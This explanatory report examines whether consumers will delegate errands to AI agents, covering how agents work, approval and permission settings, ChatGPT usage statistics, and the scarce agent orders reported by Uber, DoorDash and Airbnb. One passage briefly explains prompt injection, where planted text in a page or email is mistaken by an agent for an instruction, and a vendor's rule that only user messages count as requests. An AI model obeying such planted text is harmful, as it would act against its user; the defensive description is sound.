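# Will consumers move from asking chatbots questions to delegating tasks to AI agents, and what would that have to earn?

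## What separates asking a chatbot from delegating to an agent?

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers messages in conversation. A consumer agent is an AI system that acts in other software or on websites for a private person, over several steps that it works out itself. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and letting it act, rather than asking for an answer and acting on it yourself. More than a billion people use AI chatbots, mostly for information, advice and text. Since 2025, AI companies have also been selling consumer agents that book, buy, fill in forms and watch for problems, but it is unclear how many people will want them.

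AI companies are spending heavily on chips, data centres and power supply, well ahead of the income needed to repay it. An agent usually needs much more computing to run an errand than a chatbot needs to answer a question, and it gives its maker more to charge for. The return on that spending therefore depends partly on how much people delegate.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. With a web search, a person looks up recipes, chooses the dishes, writes a shopping list, fills a basket on a supermarket's site, picks a delivery slot and pays. With a chatbot, the person asks for a menu and gets one in seconds, with quantities for four and a shopping list. This saves the reading and arithmetic, but the person still has to do all the shopping. With an agent, the person adds a budget and a delivery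 day to the request. The agent fills the basket on the supermarket's site and reports the total, the person approves it, and the food arrives.

The chatbot and the agent may well run on the same model and propose the same menu, but the agent also places the order on the supermarket's site. A bad recipe does no harm until somebody cooks it, while a bad order has already cost money. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, makes the same distinction with email. A chatbot helps word a reply, while an agent could, at least in theory, receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

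### The working loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model takes in the goal and the information gathered so far and outputs the next action. Ordinary software carries out that action and passes the result back to the model, which outputs another action. A simple chatbot answer takes one pass, while the breakfast order might take dozens. The boundary is a little blurry because a chatbot that searches the web before answering also runs such a loop, but it only reads information and doesn't change anything in anyone's account.

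The user supplies the goal and, ideally, some limits. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, advises users of its agent, Grok Bot, to name the actions it may take and the point where it must stop. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* lists sending messages, buying things, deleting data and accepting legal terms among the actions that deserve an explicit limit. For the breakfast, the user might set a $60 ceiling, rule out a substitute for the salmon, and require the agent to ask before paying.

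Next the model drafts a plan to choose the dishes, check what the shop stocks, fill the basket, find a slot, and ask the user before paying. The plan may change after the stock check.

An agent can act in other software in two ways. Some services offer a connection built for programs, which lets the agent send a structured request such as "add two packs of item 4417". Otherwise, the agent operates the website much as a person would: the model receives a picture or text version of the page and returns a click or some typing. Grok Bot uses both methods, operating the screen directly for apps and sites that lack a clean connection (SpaceXAI, *Grok Bot*). The work usually happens on a cloud computer, a machine in the company's data centre with its own browser and files, so it continues after the user closes the app. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Meta's agent as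 a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email and calendar on command.

An agent in this position is an outside agent, made by one company and used on another company's site or app. The supermarket might instead run an in-app assistant, an AI feature inside its own product. Both could fill the same basket, but only the outside agent depends on the supermarket to allow it access.

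After each action, the agent reads the result and adjusts its next step. If the salmon is out of stock, or the basket holds two kilos of rice instead of two small packets, a model can try another product or another shop, whereas an old-fashioned script would stop or continue with the error. But the model can misread the basket and base every later step on that mistake. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page, email or file that the agent mistakes for an instruction. SpaceXAI tries to prevent this with a rule that only the user's own messages count as requests.

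An agent has to hand some steps back to the user. When Grok Bot meets a passkey, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) or a bank's card check, it gives control of its cloud computer to the user, who completes the step, presses a button and tells it to continue. OpenAI handles passwords similarly. Since 25 August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work, its product for longer jobs, have been able to sign in to websites by typing their passwords into the cloud browser themselves. OpenAI says the model never sees the password, though Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the signed-in session stays on OpenAI's machine afterwards.

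Delegating also involves an approval step, where the agent must stop and get the user's consent before it acts. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the company's agent asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, has to clear anything Muse sends to the internet. Grok Bot also has an automated reviewer, which checks each action and lets most of them run. For the rest, the user sees a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, and can allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or deny it. SpaceXAI warns that an approval covers only the proposed action and does not reverse anything already done. If the agent has already invited the breakfast guests when it asks about the salmon, refusing the salmon does not withdraw the invitations.

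The agent finishes by reporting what it did. Meta says Muse also shows a full record of its past and planned actions, which becomes more important as users supervise the agent less closely.

### Degrees of autonomy

At the low end of delegation, an agent drafts an email or fills a shopping basket, and the person sends the email or places the order. SpaceXAI recommends that new users start at this level, with read-only tasks and draft outputs.

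At the next level, the agent takes the action itself after asking the user for approval. What it can do depends as much on access settings as on approval cards. A Muse user can let the agent read mail without letting it send any, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* likewise separates reading a connected account from acting in it.

Approving every action gets tedious, so the products let users reduce how often they are asked. OpenAI's *Permission modes* lists three settings for the ChatGPT desktop app. By default, ChatGPT works on files inside a set workspace and asks the user before going further. A second setting sends those requests to an automatic reviewer, which OpenAI says can make mistakes. The third, full access, lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands online without approval, and OpenAI warns that this risks data loss and leaks. Grok Bot offers a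 similar choice for payments. If the user saves a payment card, the agent can fill it in at checkout without asking each time, so SpaceXAI tells anyone who wants to approve every payment not to save the card.

Standing responsibilities, jobs the agent carries out without a new request, are at the high end. Grok Bot's "routines" start on a schedule or when something happens, such as an email arriving. According to SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines*, each bot can hold up to 50 routines, and scheduled ones can run as often as every five minutes. A household might use one to check each morning whether a train fare has dropped. OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, go further and look for work nobody assigned. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how a dot uses read-only tools to look through the user's connected apps in the background for ways to help. In an example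 from OpenAI, an early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

That example, which OpenAI picked to make the product look good, shows that initiative and authority can vary separately, so a single scale of autonomy is misleading. The dot had a lot of initiative, since it found the job itself, but little authority, since it could not send the invoice on its own. A user who says "order the usual groceries, don't bother me" gives an agent a lot of authority but little initiative. SpaceXAI deliberately allows less authority when the agent has more initiative. An email the user requests in chat is sent as soon as the automated reviewer clears it, while an email produced by a routine generally stays a draft until the user presses Send.

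### Why "Doing" is not delegation, and what to count

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into Asking (requests for information or advice), Doing (requests for an output or a task) and Expressing (sharing views or feelings). Most Doing messages ask ChatGPT to produce text or code. Someone who asks for a cover letter and then emails it to an employer has sent a Doing message but hasn't delegated anything in the sense used here, because they took all the action themselves. A rise in Doing messages could therefore come entirely from more requests like this, without any increase in delegation.

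Message counts also understate delegation. One message can start a task of fifty steps, and an agent may read through someone's apps at night without being sent any message. Measuring a shift towards agents therefore requires not only the share of messages but also the share of users who delegate, the share of purchases that agents complete, and the share of computing that agents use.

These can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000 users who together send 200,000 messages and make 20,000 online purchases in one month. Of these users, 100 use the agent, for four errands each. Each errand takes two messages, a request and an approval, and a quarter of the errands end in a purchase. An ordinary chatbot reply uses one unit of computing, and an errand uses 100. Twenty of the agent's users also have it check a price every hour for 30 days, at ten units a check, without buying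 anything extra.

| Agents' share of | Errands only | Errands plus hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Users | 10% | 10% |
| Purchases | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Computing | 17% | 48% |

In this invented example, twenty people with a price alert bring agents to nearly half of the computing, with no noticeable effect on shops. The mechanism is real, though, and SpaceXAI warns that an hourly routine can use up a week's allowance in a day. A company could therefore report that agents account for half its computing while a retailer reports seeing hardly any, and both would be right. Each measure also has limits. The share of users depends on whether one errand a year counts, the share of purchases leaves out cancelled subscriptions and completed forms, and the share of computing reflects the load on data centres rather than income.

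### The products so far

OpenAI released Operator, an early browser agent for consumers, as a research preview in January 2025. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, combined Operator's remote browser with a tool for writing long research reports, a terminal for running code, and connections to accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI has since marked the launch post as outdated. ChatGPT Work followed, taking on long jobs across apps and files. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) presents dots as the next step, in which the AI keeps working after the user closes the chat.

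Three large launches came within two months of each other in 2026. The first, on 11 August, was Grok Bot, an early beta for paying subscribers to Grok and the coding tool Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) pitches it as a team of AI colleagues for sales, marketing and bug fixing, although the user guide also mentions booking a table for dinner. Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States, through its own app and WhatsApp, with a free version that Meta says covers most needs.

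OpenAI launched its personal AI agents, called dots, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements, budgeting and debugging computer systems among their uses. At launch, only subscribers to the more expensive plans could have one, and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, describes the first audience as mostly developers. Fried also names the startup Instinct as a competitor. Instinct makes a personal agent that people message, and it had caught Silicon Valley's attention by late September, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer.

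In Newton's trial, a dot turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, and helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking budget documents. Nearly all of that is office work, which suggests where these products started. Of the three big launches, only Muse went straight to the general public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

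## What do people use chatbots for today, and how does that compare with web search?

Most of the advice, information and text that people get from chatbots is unrelated to work. The fullest evidence covers ChatGPT and comes from OpenAI, which can classify messages that outsiders never see. It consists of a September 2025 paper and a dataset, Signals, that OpenAI has updated to September 2026. Surveys, volunteers' conversations and shops' sales records provide a partial check.

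### The 2025 baseline

Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, analysed more than a million conversations for their paper *How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI described it as the largest study so far of consumer ChatGPT use in the accompanying announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*. The team did not read the conversations. Software removed personal details, and a language model then labelled messages by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by what the user wanted. The team also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, since a request like "make it shorter" means little without context. To test the labels, the team compared them with human judgements on WildChat, a separate collection of chatbot conversations.

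Some of the analysis linked messages to users' occupations. The team did this in a "clean room", a system that releases only totals for groups of at least 100 people, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

OpenAI has published the instructions the model used to sort messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. Across the whole sample, 49% of messages were Asking, 40% were Doing and 11% were Expressing. Among work messages, 56% were Doing.

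Three topics made up nearly four-fifths of messages. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health or fitness questions, accounted for 28.3%. Writing accounted for 28.1%, and more than half of that was editing or translating text the user had supplied. Seeking information accounted for 21.3%, and programming for only 4.2%.

Usage changed quickly over the period these averages cover. In mid-2024, Asking and Doing had about equal shares of messages. A year later, Asking made up just over half of messages and Doing 35%, The Independent reported. Information seeking rose from 14% to 24% over the same year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, while writing fell from about a third of messages to about a quarter. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%.

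Work messages and Doing messages both increased that year, even though their shares fell. Work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages grew eightfold, so the total rose nearly sixfold. Doing lost about a quarter of its share, but the number of Doing messages still more than quadrupled. Most of the growth in personal use came from people who already had accounts and found other things to ask about.

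### What had changed by September 2026

OpenAI released version 3.0 of Signals on 26 October 2026. For each of 27 months, a model sorted a million messages from adults on consumer plans, using the same instructions as the 2025 paper. Most of the shares below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), for which Rijo reviewed all 24 files.

| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
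|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (coding, maths, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia (mainly images) | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Everything else | 24.3% | 37.1% |
| *Work-related, on any topic* | *51.6%* | *32.2%* |

"Everything else" is what remains after subtracting the four topics above it. It covers information seeking, chat and other self-expression, and messages the model could not classify. Information seeking makes up more than half of this category. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts it at one in five of all messages, about the same share as writing.

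The new figures can't safely be compared with those in the 2025 paper, because they come from different series. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI restated the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. The restated non-work series also starts lower. The apparent falls in information seeking, from 24% in mid-2025 to about 20%, and in non-work messages, from 73% to 67.8%, may therefore not be real. Within the new series, the changes run in the same direction as in the paper, with more personal use, less writing and more information seeking, although Southern notes that the rise in information seeking is smaller than in the earlier data.

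*From asking to doing*, an OpenAI post from August 2026, claims that AI is moving from something people ask to something they put to work, but its evidence doesn't show whether Doing has grown over time. The evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. Meanwhile, work's share of messages has fallen from about half to a third.

Some arithmetic shows how much that shrinkage matters. Suppose that 56% of work messages are Doing, as in the 2025 paper, that the rate elsewhere is half as high, and that neither rate changes. Then the overall share of Doing would be:

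- July 2024: 0.516 × 56% + 0.484 × 28% = 42%
- September 2026: 0.322 × 56% + 0.678 × 28% = 37%

The change in the mix alone lowers Doing's share by about five points, but the topics suggest a larger drop. Chatterji and colleagues found that Doing made up about half of technical help and about 80% of multimedia, and their work figures imply roughly 85% for writing. At those rates, the decline of writing and technical help lowers Doing's share by about 15 points, and the boom in images raises it by about five.

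So Doing has very probably lost share since mid-2024, but these estimates are too rough to tell whether its share has changed from the 35% of mid-2025. Asking may not have gained all the share that Doing lost, because people also chat with ChatGPT more than they did.

Even at work, a lot of chatbot use is closer to asking for advice than to producing something. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduces figures on 165 kinds of work activity. According to Rijo, the most common among Americans is making decisions, at about a fifth of work requests.

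The users have changed too. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of messages in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from 18-to-24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people 65 and over tripled, though only to 2.7%. A different mix of users would ask about different things even if nobody's habits changed. But Rijo found that topics shifted in the same direction in almost every country, age group and gender, so the change in users can't fully explain the shifts.

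For companies selling agents, the differences between ChatGPT plans may matter more than the average. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on the free plan were unrelated to work, as were 57.6% on Go, a low-cost plan. Demonstrations of the agents launched in 2026 mostly feature office chores, but the largest group of potential users comes to ChatGPT mostly for other things.

### What a count of messages can and cannot show

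With a sample of a million messages a month, the sampling error on a share like writing's is below a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to work out whether a particular message was in the sample. The noise makes figures for small groups less precise but has little effect on the global ones.

The classifier is a bigger worry because it can make the same mistake a million times. "How should I word a complaint to my landlord?" could be Asking, if the person wants advice, or Doing, if they expect a letter. A larger sample wouldn't resolve that ambiguity. In a separate study of ChatGPT conversations, discussed below, Rutgers University researchers found that 10% were about health when they gave each conversation one main subject, but 22% when they used a classifier to check every conversation for health and included emotional support.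 Neither figure is wrong, since they count different things.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, but omits enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. Workplace use may also be changing in a different direction from use on individual plans. In M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, writing dominates and use has been shifting away from search-like queries.

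Of the omissions, leaving out Codex matters most for delegation. Technical help fell from 13.5% of messages to 4.6%, and one obvious explanation is that programmers stopped pasting code into a chat window and gave the job to a coding agent. If so, part of the fall in Doing is delegation that the message counts don't include. The same could happen with household errands. If people began delegating their shopping to a separate app, ChatGPT's message counts might show only a drop in questions about shopping.

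Counting messages also gives them all equal weight, though one question about which health plan to choose may matter more to a person than fifty pictures of their dog. OpenAI sells the product it is measuring, and it chose the categories, wrote the classifier's instructions and picked the findings for its headlines. It does publish the tables under an open licence, so anyone can see that "from asking to doing" doesn't fit them very well.

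### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the best independent figure for how many Americans use chatbots. In a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, 49% of adults said they use them, compared with 33% in 2024. The 2024 survey instead asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and put the question only to those who had heard at least a little about them. That wording counts people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so if anything it should have produced a higher number. The rise therefore looks real, though its exact size is uncertain. The other 51% of adults don't use chatbots, so an agent would be their first step into AI.

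Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is the main outside source on the content of chatbot conversations. Nearly 74,000 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations with the researchers, who analysed 3.4 million of them from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover about 65,700 adults, who averaged about 52 conversations each, or one a week. That is modest use for such a well-known product, although one conversation can run to dozens of messages.

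Health was the largest of 28 subjects, ahead of work and of making images. People asked a question in 80% of health conversations and wanted ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%. Politics, government and law came up in 7.8% of conversations, and more than half of those dealt with the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Someone with a question about their own benefits claim usually has a form to fill in, and they complete it themselves after ChatGPT explains it.

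These results are consistent with OpenAI's view that people mostly consult the chatbot, but they don't prove it. The Rutgers team counts conversations while OpenAI counts messages, and health naturally attracts questions. People willing to share their chats with a university may also differ from those who aren't, or may have kept their most private questions out of the account those chats came from.

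### How much of it is shopping?

The maker of a consumer agent could most easily earn money from errands that involve a purchase, and people seem to bring purchases to chatbots sometimes. In a US panel, 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations showed an intention to buy, and most of ChatGPT's responses named no brand (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*). At that rate, a person with one conversation a week would have three or four shopping conversations a year. Heavy users would have many more.

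Shopping's share of chatbot use may have been growing, at least for a while. *How Customers Are Using AI Search*, by the consulting firm Bain, shows shopping rising from 7.8% to 9.8% of ChatGPT searches between January and June 2025. Total use grew by 70% over the same months, so the number of shopping queries roughly doubled. The panel's 6.9% isn't evidence of a later decline, because Bain counted searches and the panel counted conversations.

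Few of these conversations led directly to a recorded sale. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze tracked 973 online shops, with combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, from August 2024 to July 2025. Nordqvist (2026), in *ChatGPT referrals converted better than paid social in an online retail study*, reports that they counted just over 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT and 164 million through traditional channels, so ChatGPT accounted for about one purchase in 3,300. Near the end of the study, visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to order than visitors from paid social media, but less likely than visitors from most other channels.

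The figure of one in 3,300 understates ChatGPT's influence on what people buy, probably by a lot. A shop can credit ChatGPT with a sale only when someone clicks a link in the chat. If someone asks ChatGPT which kettle to buy, reads the answer, and then types the shop's name into Google, the shop records the sale as a search referral. The study also ended more than a year before the agent launches of 2026. It does measure fairly well how rarely people went straight from the chat to the checkout during the study period.

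### The size of chatbot use next to Google's

Comparing chatbots with search engines means deciding which messages count as search-like queries, or requests for facts, products, places or news that a person could have looked for with a search engine. OpenAI's information-seeking topic is a narrow version that covers specific facts, products to buy, and recipes. The Asking category is much wider and also includes how-to and health questions, many of which people have typed into search engines for decades, as well as tutoring, personal advice and other requests that people wouldn't usually type into one.

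ChatGPT's search-like use in mid-2025 was about 4% of Google's search volume if only information seeking counts, and about 9% if all Asking messages count. People sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU. Information seeking made up 24% of these, or about 600 million a day, and Asking made up about half, or about 1.3 billion. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day.

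OpenAI has claimed a much higher figure, that ChatGPT's search-intent queries equal one-fifth of Google's volume, or about 2.7 billion a day. If one message in five is search-like, people would have to send ChatGPT almost 14 billion messages a day, more than five times the mid-2025 number. If every Asking message counts, 5.5 billion would be enough, a little over double. Doubling is believable for a service that has gone from 700 million weekly users to more than a billion people, but a fivefold rise is much harder to believe. The claim therefore probably counts every Asking message as a search, including requests for help with algebra homework.

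Chatbot messages and web searches don't match well as units either. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a weekend in Lisbon, then asks "what about in March?" and "somewhere cheaper?", has sent three messages. On Google, the same person might run three searches, or run one and open six pages.

Browsing data avoid some of these problems, because a third party counts both chatbot and search engine use. PYMNTS's *AI-Powered Chatbots Capture 5.6% of Desktop Browser-Based Search Traffic* reports figures from Datos, a firm that tracks web use. In June 2025, 5.6% of US desktop browser searches went to chatbots rather than search engines, up from 2.48% a year earlier and 1.3% in January 2024. These figures leave out phone apps, which many people use to talk to chatbots, so they could miss a large part of the change. They are also well over a year old and, at that rate of growth, probably out of date.

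Google has been making search more like a chatbot. It puts AI-written summaries above the links, and its AI Mode answers in conversation. In a September 2025 Bain survey of 1,500 people, 46% said they used the AI summaries in search engines. In *US GenAI Consumer Adoption Forecast H1 2026*, Elliott and Liu (2026) forecast that Google's chatbot-like products, Gemini and AI Mode, will together have more US users than ChatGPT by 2027, although ChatGPT's users are heavier users. Their reasoning is that people who already search with Google encounter its AI without going elsewhere.

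Comparing chatbot use with search use is therefore a poor guide to behaviour. A person can stop reading web pages and start relying on AI answers without searching Google any less.

### Replaced searches and new questions

A question to a chatbot may replace a web search. It may also lead to one, for example when someone gets a hotel recommendation and then looks up the reviews. Or it may be something the person would never have searched for.

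The Datos figures are consistent with any of these. For every 100 desktop searches on search engines, there were about 2.5 on chatbots in June 2024 and 5.9 a year later. If all the extra chatbot queries were new, search engines lost no searches. If the total number of queries stayed the same and each extra chatbot query replaced a search, search engines lost about 3% of their searches. Chatbots' share would rise in both cases, so the increase alone doesn't show which one happened.

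The topics of ChatGPT messages give a rough idea of how much chatbot use replaces web search. Writing and multimedia together make up 30% of messages. Web search could never edit your email or draw a picture for you, so these uses are mostly new or replace something else, such as doing the task yourself or asking a friend. Information seeking, at about 20%, is the most likely to replace search. Practical guidance, the biggest topic, falls in between. A search engine could always find instructions for bleeding a radiator, but it could not examine a photo of the radiator and answer follow-up questions about it.

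There are also signs that people's use grows as they add new kinds of request. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The task figure is the weaker evidence, because it counts every kind of task a person has *ever* tried and so can only go up. Both six-month results come only from accounts opened between mid-October and about the end of November 2025, because later accounts didn't have six months of history when the sample ended in May 2026. The growth in messages is better evidence, because the number could have fallen. It suggests that people find more to ask over time, but it doesn't show how often the same people use Google.

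To determine how chatbot use affects web search, researchers would need records of the same people's browsing before and after they start using a chatbot, on both phones and computers, and records from similar people who never start. Comparing chatbot users with everyone else would mislead, because people who look up a lot of things are probably quicker to try a chatbot. The study would also have to sort searches by purpose. Many people use Google just to reach a site they already know, such as by typing a bank's name to find its login page. A chatbot answer does not replace those searches, but an agent that logged in and paid the bill might.

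Follow-up searches are hard to detect from ChatGPT conversations alone. In the political conversations that Rutgers University studied, people asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. They may have taken nearly every answer on trust, or they may have checked answers on Google, in which case using the chatbot led to additional searches.

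## How many consumers let agents act for them?

People who ask a chatbot what to buy still place nearly all of their orders themselves. Several million people have tried an agent, but in autumn 2026 the big apps for rides, meals and holiday homes got almost no orders from agents.

Uber gave the most precise figures. On its 4 November earnings call, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy told analysts that agents had booked four rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries in total (Osmonbekov, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, 2026). That is about 1.6 orders per million. The total is consistent with Uber's 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, or about 315 million a week (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). Uber had 215 million monthly customers that quarter, so even if a different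 person placed each of the 504 agent orders, only about one customer in 430,000 used an agent that week.

DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, gave a vaguer figure on 29 October, saying agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total" since they started running. DoorDash handles billions of orders a year, according to TechSpot's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI* (2026). If it handles two billion a year, and agents placed 500 in the seven weeks since Muse launched, they accounted for about two orders per million, close to Uber's rate.

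Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave no count, but said on 5 November that a "very non-material number" of the company's nearly half a million daily bookings came through agents such as Muse and Instinct. This is much weaker evidence than Uber's, because an executive could fairly call 0.5% of bookings immaterial, and that would be about 2,500 bookings a day, or about 3,000 times Uber's rate.

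### What the order counts could miss

At Halloween, Muse was less than eight weeks old and open only to adults in the United States. Dots were less than five weeks old and came only with OpenAI's more expensive plans. Uber's 320 million orders, however, come from its worldwide business. If a quarter of them were American, and every agent order was too, the American rate would be about six per million, which is still tiny but four times the worldwide rate.

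Uber may also have missed some agents, because an agent that clicks through the website in the customer's account can look just like the customer. Shops, similarly, can see agents visiting but can't tie the visits to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). But even if Uber caught only one agent order in a hundred, agents would still have placed only about 50,000 orders that week, or one in every 6,300.

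The three companies have some reason to play down outside agents, since all three are developing their own AI features and would presumably rather deal with customers directly. But executives who mislead investors on an earnings call can get into legal trouble, and Uber's numbers are specific enough that errors in them would embarrass the company.

A bigger limitation is that the figures cover only rides, meals and holiday homes, a small part of what an agent might do. People can order a ride or a meal in about a minute, and many enjoy choosing a holiday home. Nobody publishes similar counts for cancelling subscriptions, completing forms or making insurance claims, where an agent might save more trouble. The figures are therefore strong evidence about using agents to order dinner, but much weaker evidence about delegation in general.

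### How many people have tried an agent?

There seem to be no public user totals for Muse, dots, Instinct or the agent features in Google's Gemini. The closest substitute is Muse's ranking in the US App Store, where it reached the top in October, according to TechSpot. An app store chart mostly reflects how many people are installing an app, so someone who abandons Muse after two questions raises its ranking as much as someone who gives it access to their inbox.

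Uber's count of agent orders could be small because people who use agents don't order meals with them, or because hardly anyone has an agent. Without user totals, the count fits either explanation. Assuming each order came from a different person, if a million Uber customers used an agent for something that week, only one in 2,000 of them used it to order from Uber. If just 10,000 did, the figure was one in 20. The first explanation is probably closer, because Muse is very unlikely to have topped the App Store with a few thousand users, though installing an agent isn't the same as using it.

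The best user numbers are for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in 2025. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that the agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch. They were about 11% of the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT and used it each week. A few months later, it had fewer than a million paying weekly users, which would be under 3% of the same group.

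OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users at the time, or 68 million people, would use the agent. At its peak, the agent reached about 6% of that target. Only subscribers could use it, and they made up just 5% of weekly users, so OpenAI would have missed the target even if every subscriber had used the agent.

The drop in users is more informative than the peak. Four million people tried an agent, and at least three-quarters of that number had stopped using it a few months later. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* lists several reasons. Some people couldn't work out what to use it for, others didn't know it existed, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security. Lack of awareness can't explain the drop, since people who didn't know about the agent never used it, but the other reasons can. Some of them may apply less to the agents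 of 2026, which run on much better models.

People have used agents more steadily at work. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, grew from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to roughly 8 million by mid-July, according to company figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

### What early users asked an agent to do

The most detailed record of what people do with a general-purpose agent comes from Perplexity, an AI search company. In July 2025 it launched Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can click, type and use connected apps such as email. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analyses hundreds of millions of requests that Comet's users made between 9 July and 22 October. Five of its six authors work at Perplexity. The company withheld the number of people who used the agent, so the study can show which users delegated more than others, and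 what they delegated, but not what share of Comet's users delegated anything.

The team counted a request as "agentic" if the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected app. An ordinary web search didn't qualify. Anyone who made at least one agentic request counted as an "adopter", including people who tried the agent once and never again.

People who had access to Comet from the first day made a little under twice as many agentic requests per week of access, on average, as those who got access when it opened to everyone on 2 October. The early users averaged nine times as many requests per person in total, but they had 15 weeks of access and the later group had three.

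People in digital technology jobs made up 28% of adopters and 26% of Comet's users, so they were only slightly more likely than the average user to adopt the agent. Marketing and sales workers were 7% of users but made 10.5% of agentic requests. Across countries, agent use per person closely tracked national income and years of schooling. These figures cover people who had already chosen to install an AI browser, and they probably weren't typical consumers.

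The team took a random sample of 100,000 agent users and had a model classify all of their agentic requests. Personal matters accounted for 55% of requests, work for 30% and education for 16%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Shopping made up 10% and travel 7%, but most of those requests were for finding or comparing things. A request that involved both searching and buying can count in both of the middle columns below.

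| Kind of errand | Requests that included searching | Requests that included buying or booking | Buying or booking, as a share of all agentic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 72% | under 5% | under 0.45% |
| Services | 55% | 20% | 0.21% |
| Flights and other transport | 93% | 9.5% | 0.26% |
| Lodging | 93% | 5.5% | 0.10% |
| Restaurants | 74% | 25% | 0.09% |

Yang and colleagues list only tasks that appear in more than 5% of requests of a given kind, and buying goods isn't on the list. People asked the agent to buy or book something in roughly 0.7% to 1.1% of requests, based on the sum of the last column. That is very little for a product that Perplexity promoted partly for booking flights and making purchases.

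Even this is a count of what people asked for, because the classifier worked from descriptions of users' intent rather than purchase records. Its task labels matched a checked set of 1,000 requests 81% of the time. A set that size would contain only about one lodging booking, so the small percentages in the table are rough, but the gap between searching and buying is too wide for such errors to explain easily.

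Several other kinds of action were each more common than all purchases and bookings combined. About 4.3% of requests involved managing account settings or profiles, 2.3% completing job applications, 1.8% deleting or unsubscribing from emails, and 1.4% sending social media or text messages. Over time, requests shifted from travel and entertainment towards documents, study and job hunting. People may have tried the agent on travel tasks first and then kept using it for paperwork.

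This evidence is more than a year old. The day after the data ended, Perplexity began replacing the agent with a version that it says performs 23% better. Some people may buy more through a better agent, but Uber's and DoorDash's counts from a year later give no sign that many do.

### An assistant inside a travel app

Customers should find it easier to adopt an in-app assistant than an outside agent, because they already use the app and don't have to share a password. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, measured how many people used such an assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. The assistant, Wendao, opens from a floating icon in the app. It answers questions about trips and suggests things to book, but the study treats booking as a separate step taken by the traveller, so using Wendao is mostly asking rather than delegating.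 The study's figures therefore show how many people accept AI help when it is one tap away.

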